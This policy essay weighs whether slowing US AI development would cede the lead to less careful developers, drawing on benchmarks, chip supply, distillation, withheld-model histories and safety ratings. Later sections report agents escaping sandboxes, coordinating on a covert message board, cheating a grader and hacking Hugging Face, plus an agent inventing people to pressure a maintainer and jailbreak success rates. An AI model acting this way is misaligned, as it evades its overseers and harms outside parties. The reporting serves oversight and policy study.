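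The choice of index mattered just as much for K3. On the older Intelligence Index, scaling01 put K3 about a month and a half behind the US frontier. With a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's September scores, quoted earlier, imply a similar lag. K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes about four and a half months to rise that far. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's index.

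The leaders' unreleased models are a second reason to think the gap is larger. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then gave it only to selected partners. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back, and argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if those models were public. Both companies have since released them, and the models' scores only partly support that prediction. K3.1 Pro outscored them on the old index, but GPT-6 Astra leads it by 11 points on the new one.

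Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to delay releasing them. thezvi writes that DeepSeek released its R1 model as soon as it was at all viable, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was. US companies also test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead.

Overall, thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the frontier, with a best guess of six. The lag was longer for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, estimated that lag at about eight months. K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions, in part because of distillation.

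### Whether a follower has enough chips to lead

A follower that is four to eight months behind is close enough to copy most of what the leaders do. Taking the lead is harder because, as in the worked model, the follower has to progress faster on its own than the slowed leader and can no longer learn what works from the companies ahead of it. People who doubt that a Chinese company could do this usually argue that it would not have enough computing power.

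Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case at the greatest length. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the Chinese companies, and it wrote the paper to persuade the US government to tighten controls on chips and to punish distillation. The paper contains three figures that people are likely to repeat, and the support for each is different.

- *Huawei will produce 4 percent of NVIDIA's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.* Anthropic takes this from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. It compares two manufacturers' planned output, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies already use.
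- *The US will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.* Anthropic attributes this to "one study" and attaches a condition, which is that the US strengthens its restrictions. It doesn't describe the present.
- *The US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.* This is Anthropic's own projection of what might be possible if the government adopts its proposals. Anthropic's estimate of the actual lead in May was "at least several months".

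Anthropic itself gives the main reason not to treat the first figure as China's share of the world's AI chips. It cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and that US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to NVIDIA's advanced GB300 chips, according to The Decoder. If Chinese developers are getting around the export controls on this scale, they have more computing power than Huawei's chips alone would provide.

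There is evidence of a shortage from outside Anthropic, though. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it couldn't serve the demand. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, covered the next release under a headline that describes Kimi as wanting everything while its chips are limited, *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the 2.8-trillion-parameter base model it had built for K3 and used much more computing power for post-training. The score on the old Intelligence Index rose from about 44 to 55 in 99 days. A company short of chips can evidently still improve its models quickly for a while by doing more post-training on an existing base model. It may not be able to do that indefinitely, and Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger.

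Money for chips is becoming less of a problem for Moonshot. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to over $1 billion in August, and it may reach $2 billion by the end of the year. This revenue is small compared with the leaders' budgets, but as it grows, Moonshot is held back less by money and more by the supply of chips, which the US government can influence.

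If US developers slowed down, followers would have less to copy but would still be short of chips, which they would need most once they could no longer copy. Anthropic argues that finding better training methods takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work. A company that copies can skip most of the failed experiments that a leading company has to run.

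### How much Kimi K3 owes to US models

Fortune reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. People who have looked at K3 disagree about how much distillation helped, though few doubt that it did.

The Decoder sees support for the accusation in K3's uneven results. The model did well on general benchmarks and badly in the joint hacking test, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Fable refuses most hacking requests, so it would have supplied few hacking examples. This explanation looks weaker since the release of K3.1 Pro. Within months, Moonshot brought the same base model up to Mythos 5's level on AISI's simulated attacks, although the best US models provide little hacking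 material to distill. General programming skill carries over to hacking, so distillation may have helped indirectly. But the lag in hacking has stayed at roughly four to seven months through some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, which is hard to explain if Chinese developers can improve only at skills they can distill from US models.

The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to use Fable's outputs in the last stages of training, but far too little to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around them. Moonshot could have been using outputs from older Claude models for longer.

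Nobody outside Moonshot can put a reliable number on the total. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of how much each factor contributed to K3, but it is unclear how confident Leech would be in the figures. thezvi writes that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doesn't think distillation can explain away K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

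Deciding what to count is part of the difficulty. scaling01 points out that even using a stronger model only to grade a weaker model's answers can count as distillation. Gan's 81 percent estimate covers everything a follower learns from the leader, including from published papers and former employees, so it is compatible with the view that distillation explains only a modest part of K3.

Moonshot also has techniques of its own. It built K3 with two changes to the standard design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which affect how information passes along a text and between the layers of the network. K3 is also divided into 896 specialised parts, or "experts", and uses only 16 at a time, which keeps a very large model affordable to run. Moonshot says these changes, together with better training methods and data, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its K2 model, so it needs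 about 40 percent of the computing power for the same result. The figure is Moonshot's own, and some of the gain may come from ideas it found in others' papers. But a model's answers don't reveal how to redesign its internal structure, so Moonshot can't have got these design changes by distilling Claude. *America First* adds that US labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered.

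This is the best public evidence that a leading Chinese developer's self-sustained rate is well above zero, but it isn't enough to estimate the rate. Trend lines aren't enough either, because they all describe progress made while US models were available to learn from.

### If followers copy, can they lead?

Warnings about Chinese AI often claim both that Chinese companies keep up by copying US models and that China would take the lead if the US slowed down. *America First* points out that the first claim undermines the second. A company that depends on a leader for its progress may be racing to keep up, but that gives no reason to think it could take over once it has no new models to copy.

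Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that China's labs "simply do not have sufficient domestic compute to compete", and that they have stayed close through smuggled or offshore chips and distillation. The paper is about export controls and doesn't discuss a slowdown, but its argument for them also supports the view that the US has room to slow. To argue that the danger of being overtaken is greater, Anthropic would have to concede that Chinese companies can manage well without American help.

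The best answer is that a company may copy because copying is easier than doing its own research, even if it could manage without. thezvi observes that Moonshot would distil even if it gained only a little from it. The share of K3 that comes from US models therefore doesn't show how much Moonshot needed them. If Moonshot could no longer copy US models, it could move people and chips from imitation to its own research. It would also keep everything it had already learned, including a near-frontier model to help with the work, so its progress would slow by less than the share it now copies.

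I find no public evidence strong enough to say by how much less.

The answer is weakest for developers with the fewest chips, because research takes more computing power than imitation. thezvi thinks the Chinese government has chosen to follow fast, and expects that switching to leading would be "a huge, difficult and expensive transition" and would take a while even if the US paused completely. The argument in *America First* therefore depends more on the chip shortage than on distillation. It would be much weaker if the US relaxed its export controls, or if Chinese manufacturers did far better than their roadmaps suggest.

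A follower that depends on the leader would also take longer to overtake it, but it still could. Suppose every US developer stopped completely and the follower was actually four to eight months behind. In the worked model, the follower would pass them in 5.5 to 11 months if it could sustain half the frontier's previous pace, and in 8 to 16 months if it could sustain a fifth. It would take longer still if the follower found it hard to switch from following to leading.

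A complete stop of more than about a year would probably put a Chinese developer in the lead, even one that now copies a great deal. If the US developers instead slowed to half their present speed, neither follower would pass them. It is unclear from public evidence which follower Moonshot more closely resembles.

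## What followed when a developer held back

The leading US developers have never all stopped at once, so nobody has seen how well Moonshot or any other follower does without them. But individual developers have held back models they had already built. The table lists the four best-known cases.

| Model | What the developer held back | Until | First comparable model from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
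| OpenAI's GPT-2 | The full trained model, from February 2019 | November 2019 | A copy by two graduates, August 2019 |
| Google's LaMDA | General public access, from May 2021 | March 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Any public release, from spring 2022 | March 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | General release, from April 2026 | June 2026, when Fable 5 came out | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April or GPT-5.6 Sol in June, depending on the test |

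### GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published a paper explaining how it worked, but at first released only a version with 124 million parameters rather than the full model with 1.5 billion. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

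Other developers went ahead with similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Later that month two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own full-size copy online. When OpenAI released the original, it noted that larger models were already public, but it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

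For a few months, though, OpenAI's caution did influence what some of its followers published, even if it did not stop anyone training larger models. Hugging Face, which built tools for language models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and of a similar model called Grover.

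OpenAI and its research partners used the nine months to study misuse. They showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. In a survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi says GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but the original concern was highly reasonable.

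The staged release delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months. This fits the ratchet objection well, because OpenAI had published enough for outsiders to rebuild the model without waiting for its release. It gives the reply less support, because although followers carried on, as the first premise predicts, OpenAI did not lose its place by waiting. It continued its research and in 2020 announced GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

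### Google's chatbots and the first Claude

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but outsiders could use it only in a small trial. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, pushed for a public version. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives turned them down, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

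Google also had a business to protect. In December 2022, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google announced a competitor, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public in March 2023.

This case fits the reply best of the four. Google held back a strong model, partly for safety, and OpenAI, a smaller rival, took the lead with the public. Google needed years to recover, although it has since returned to the top of some rankings. But the case also fits the ratchet objection, because OpenAI had built its models on Google's transformer, and Google kept publishing research while it withheld its chatbots. Google therefore gave up much of the benefit that slower releases bring in the worked model.

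Google's reluctance to release LaMDA may still have delayed the field. If LaMDA had been as popular in 2021 as ChatGPT was in 2022, the commercial race could have started more than a year earlier. But LaMDA might equally have attracted little notice, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 without starting such a race.

People also disagree about whether such a delay is useful. Some argue that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a boom that starts later moves faster and leaves less time to study each generation of models. Others argue that the race after ChatGPT itself drew huge investment into AI chips, and that without that race a later boom would have had fewer chips to use.

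Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 had less effect. The company said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version the previous spring and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers once the best public models had come closer to matching it. ChatGPT came out about six months after Anthropic trained Claude, so the decision could have delayed the public race by about six months at most.

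A developer that holds back a model can still prompt competitors to release theirs sooner. According to a 2023 article in The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Claude contributed to the race Anthropic wanted to avoid even while Anthropic kept it private.

By holding back Claude, Anthropic gave up an early chance at the consumer market, but probably not a lead in capability. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it privately had a stronger model than Claude well before most people had heard of either company. OpenAI also held back GPT-4 for about seven months of testing and was not overtaken. The Claude case mainly supports the weaker claim that one company holding back achieves little by itself.

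### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

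Anthropic made this choice voluntarily, at least at first. It wrote in the system card, which describes the model and its testing, that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. Later that month the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios, so the government also influenced how long the restriction lasted.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 16 days later. Early tests put the two models close together, but Epoch AI found that some of them had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. By the end of June, OpenAI also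 had GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks. OpenAI therefore took between 16 days and about twelve weeks to catch up, depending on the test.

OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's decision, because 16 days is far too short to train such a model. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was seeing "similar results" with its own coding model. The same source explains that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was largely a by-product of better general coding, which every leading developer was working on. Anthropic's lead was smaller than it thought, and releasing the model widely would not have increased it.

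The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Many risky requests to Fable 5, including some about hacking and biology, go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged this arrangement safe enough after internal and external testing. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for almost seven weeks by then, so a longer wait would have protected the public less than it would have in April.

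Defenders used the time to look for flaws, and by June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that rise probably came from heavier spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. The model found only one minor flaw in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked. Anthropic said that checking and patching flaws had become the slowest part of the work.

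If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have used it straight away. Because it did not, and because OpenAI also kept strict safeguards on its public models, no model of this strength that anyone could modify was available until November. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable in hacking ability to the slightly stronger Mythos 5, appeared 200 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI describes the time before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders.

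This fits the ratchet objection, as does Moonshot's release policy. The company removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, each advance by Anthropic or OpenAI raises the level of cyber capability that Moonshot considers acceptable to release. AI21 reasoned similarly in 2019, but its limit was the size of models already public.

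### A suspension ordered by the government

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. The government gave no details in writing, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The government lifted the order after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

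The suspension was too short to show whether a rival would have taken Anthropic's place. But unlike Anthropic, the government could restrain the next company too. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The suspension also affects the dispute over how much Moonshot took from Fable. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just 37 days after Fable's launch, and Fable was switched off for about half of that time. Moonshot would have had roughly 18 days to collect Fable's answers through ordinary accounts. That makes it less likely that Fable contributed much to K3, though it doesn't rule out the use of some outputs late in training.

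### Holding back a release and holding back research

In all four cases, the developer held back a finished model while continuing its research. Anthropic delayed its own use of Mythos Preview, which it had not done with any earlier model, but only for a 24-hour review of whether the model would damage the company's systems.

People who cite Google and ChatGPT as a warning against slowing down are therefore citing a decision about products. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers and publicity, and perhaps the revenue to pay for its next one. If it stops research, it also gives up its technical lead, which is the loss the reply is about. None of the four developers stopped research, so the cases leave the second premise largely untested. They do support the first premise, because each time somebody else carried on and offered something comparable within 18 months.

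Even for releases, the record gives no reason to think that developers who wait usually lose their position. Google clearly lost its place, but OpenAI was still ahead after GPT-2, and Anthropic again had the top-ranked model in the autumn of 2026, a few months after the Mythos restriction ended. How long a developer could safely wait probably depended on how close its competitors already were and how much it had published, but four cases are too few to separate the two effects.

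The known cases also probably favour the view that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers. Restraint becomes famous when a rival does what the cautious company would not, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. If a developer quietly shelved a dangerous line of research and nobody else took it up for years, outsiders might never learn of it.

We also cannot observe what would have happened if a developer had made the opposite choice. Anthropic argues in *2028* that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. But if Anthropic had never built the model, the dates suggest that OpenAI would have been first, by about the end of June, followed by Moonshot in October at the earliest. This assumes that neither company was relying on Anthropic's work or reacting to its announcement. If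 that is roughly right, Anthropic's restraint could have put OpenAI in front rather than a Chinese company, and OpenAI also restricted its strongest hacking tools to vetted users.

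## Whether the next developers in line are less careful

The reply's third premise is that whoever takes over would be less careful than the developer that slowed down. If only Anthropic slowed, the new leader would be OpenAI or Google. If all three slowed, it could be Meta, SpaceX or a Chinese company. The premise may be true of only some of these successors.

### Ratings of the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of how careful the companies are. The institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on it. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The table also gives the overall scores from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). The "risk assessment" grade covers the company's own and outsiders' tests for dangerous abilities.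 A "safety framework" is a document in which a company sets out the dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
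| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | no score | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leaders score far above everyone else. Since December, Meta has narrowed the gap somewhat, while xAI and the three Chinese companies have fallen further behind. Part of this change may be due to the indicators the institute added on safety incidents and military use. The leaders run documented tests for dangerous abilities, work with outside testers and pay people who find weaknesses. The US government has also tested some of their models, and it asked OpenAI for the early limits on GPT-5.6 to allow for such tests (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

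Among the developers trailing the top three, Chinese companies don't consistently score lower than Western ones. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, scores between Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral scores lowest. If the top three slowed and xAI took the lead, the new leader would be about as careful, by this measure, as a Chinese one.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so reviewers can't easily tell a careless company from a secretive one. This could be unfair to Chinese companies, which answer to national laws and technical standards and have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to correct for this, but they still found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and one comment called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". The index does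 not grade Moonshot, the follower closest to the frontier.

Anthropic makes a similar comparison in *2028*, writing that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Some of the other ten may have run tests without publishing the results. This lack of reporting seems to have continued into 2026, at least at Z.ai. When CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on whether outsiders could hijack the model while it was working for a user.

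### How well the models refuse

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's best-known figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. CAISI sent DeepSeek's R1-0528 plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. The model answered 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

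CAISI is not neutral. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the non-profit research group FAR.AI found similar results with a newer model. In its *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards at least 98 percent of the time.

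Some US models did badly as well. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four US models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but an attacker could get that help from either Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google is one of the three leaders, and its earlier models also had ordinary safety results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from a Stanford safety benchmark, on which Alibaba's Qwen3 got 0.79 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.74. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored at least 0.90, and Grok 4 came last with 0.40, below DeepSeek's R1. In *A Safety Report*, which covers models that can read images, Gemini 3 Pro and an Alibaba model both fell to about 60 percent on one test.

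Google's newer models may be better protected. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the rate at 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026.

The open-weight models also differ widely from one another. In December 2026 the model-comparison site Arena tested 15 of them on 735 harmful requests picked from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on each model, with tools the model could use to carry it out. ifeng Tech's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15 percent of runs on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, 8.4 percent, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2 percent. Arena hasn't tested closed models this way yet, so the results can't show how Moonshot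 compares with Anthropic, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which Chinese company would take the lead.

Refusals give less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train them away. Companies that sell access to closed models can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave these out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore describes a safety index that tests open-weight models without classifiers and closed models through their makers' own services. For misuse, a company's decision to publish its weights probably matters more than how well it taught the model to refuse.

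### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to people with bad intentions. They provide little evidence of whether a developer can control the models it is still testing, which the leading developers have a poor record of doing.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks and run programs on their own. To see what they could do, OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had put each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through a shared service for installing software, which they also used as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and into part of OpenAI's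 own research network.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some noted in their reasoning that this went beyond their task and joined in anyway. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling,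 accounted for about 5 percent, according to Greenblatt (2026), a post with the same title as METR's.

OpenAI's actions before and during the attack bear more directly on the third premise. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. It then isolated the model, delayed some of its most advanced training and tightened its security. The safety index's evidence ends in early June, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect any of this.

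OpenAI was not the only company to have such an accident. Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from an environment that was supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Amodei acknowledges this, and thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more cases, at all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

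Outside testers have found similar problems with the leaders' models. The UK's AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge with internet access and some of the safeguards switched off. In 122 runs, it found 19 actions that clearly went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the results under the headline *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* ("Some US AI models found in testing to persistently engage in harmful behaviour"). Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use.

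Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a sandbox, one that AISI had designed, according to researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Unlike the American models, it did not try to attack other companies. That doesn't make Moonshot more careful than OpenAI, because K3 was worse at hacking, the tests were different, and a company that runs fewer tests or reports less will have fewer known accidents. We can't use the incidents to rank the companies, but they make it harder for the leaders to argue that the most dangerous systems are safe with them.

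Some of the leaders' promises have also weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. NPR reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

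### Growing concern in China

Chinese officials have begun to talk about the same dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human control, and that an explosive growth in AI's intelligence might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the think tank Carnegie considered this the strongest statement on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Earlier that month, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development through use.

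An essay and a plan for standards are weak evidence of what companies do. Anthropic accepts that more people in China's laboratories and policy circles now worry about safety, but says this has not raised the laboratories' practices to the level of US companies. The safety index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected the rules they work under. If that is right, stricter rules could make all of them more careful fairly quickly, and a comparison based on 2025 or 2026 could be out of date by the time one of them took the lead. Moonshot decided to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which is a small sign that a company can also act before the rules require it.

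### Every developer can say the same

The runner in Grace's thin-ice story expects to be more careful than Bob, but Bob may well think he is the more careful one. OpenAI can point to xAI as less careful, xAI to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek to the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face. If each developer races because it expects to be more careful than the next, they all race, regardless of which ones are right.

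These companies could all be sincere. Each knows its own precautions, including the secret ones, but sees only what its competitors make public. The institute behind the safety index had the same problem when it tried to compare what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Even a company that judged the evidence honestly would therefore tend to overrate itself, and these companies also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the conclusion.

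The reply applies only if the particular developer that would take over is less careful than the one that slows. On the July 2026 scores, most of the leaders could not claim this about slowing alone. If Google slowed while it was in front, Anthropic or OpenAI would take its place, and both score higher. If OpenAI slowed, the likeliest successor would be Anthropic, which also scores higher. Only Anthropic could say that its likely successor, OpenAI, was less careful, but the difference between them is 0.38 points, about one step on the grading scale, and the ratings are too rough for one step to mean much. Anthropic scores 1.78 points higher than Z.ai, the highest-rated Chinese company. The third premise therefore has little support when one leader slows and considerably more when they all do.

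### What outside evidence could settle

A company's own account can't show that it is more careful than its rivals, but outsiders can settle part of the question by giving competing developers the same tests. FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard. At least some developers already use each of the standard's defences in their products, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impractical.

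Such tests cover finished products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so no public benchmark could have shown how well OpenAI was monitoring them. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

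The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how much access matters. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including their private reasoning. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the information most needed to compare developers' care. METR also says that its staff, while drafting the report, kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions.

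To settle the third premise, evaluators would need equal access to Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI. They could then compare how long each company takes to notice that its agents have left a sandbox, whether the person who notices can get the tests stopped, and how soon the company warns the victims. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access on 26 May and the alert that led to a full investigation. Nobody outside the other companies has a comparable figure for them.

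There is good evidence that DeepSeek and xAI protect their models against misuse less well than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Much less is known about how well any follower controls its own agents, and most of what is known about the leaders' control of their agents comes from cases where it failed.

### Why it matters who is first

People use the reply when they are worried about quite different things, and first place is not equally important to all of them.

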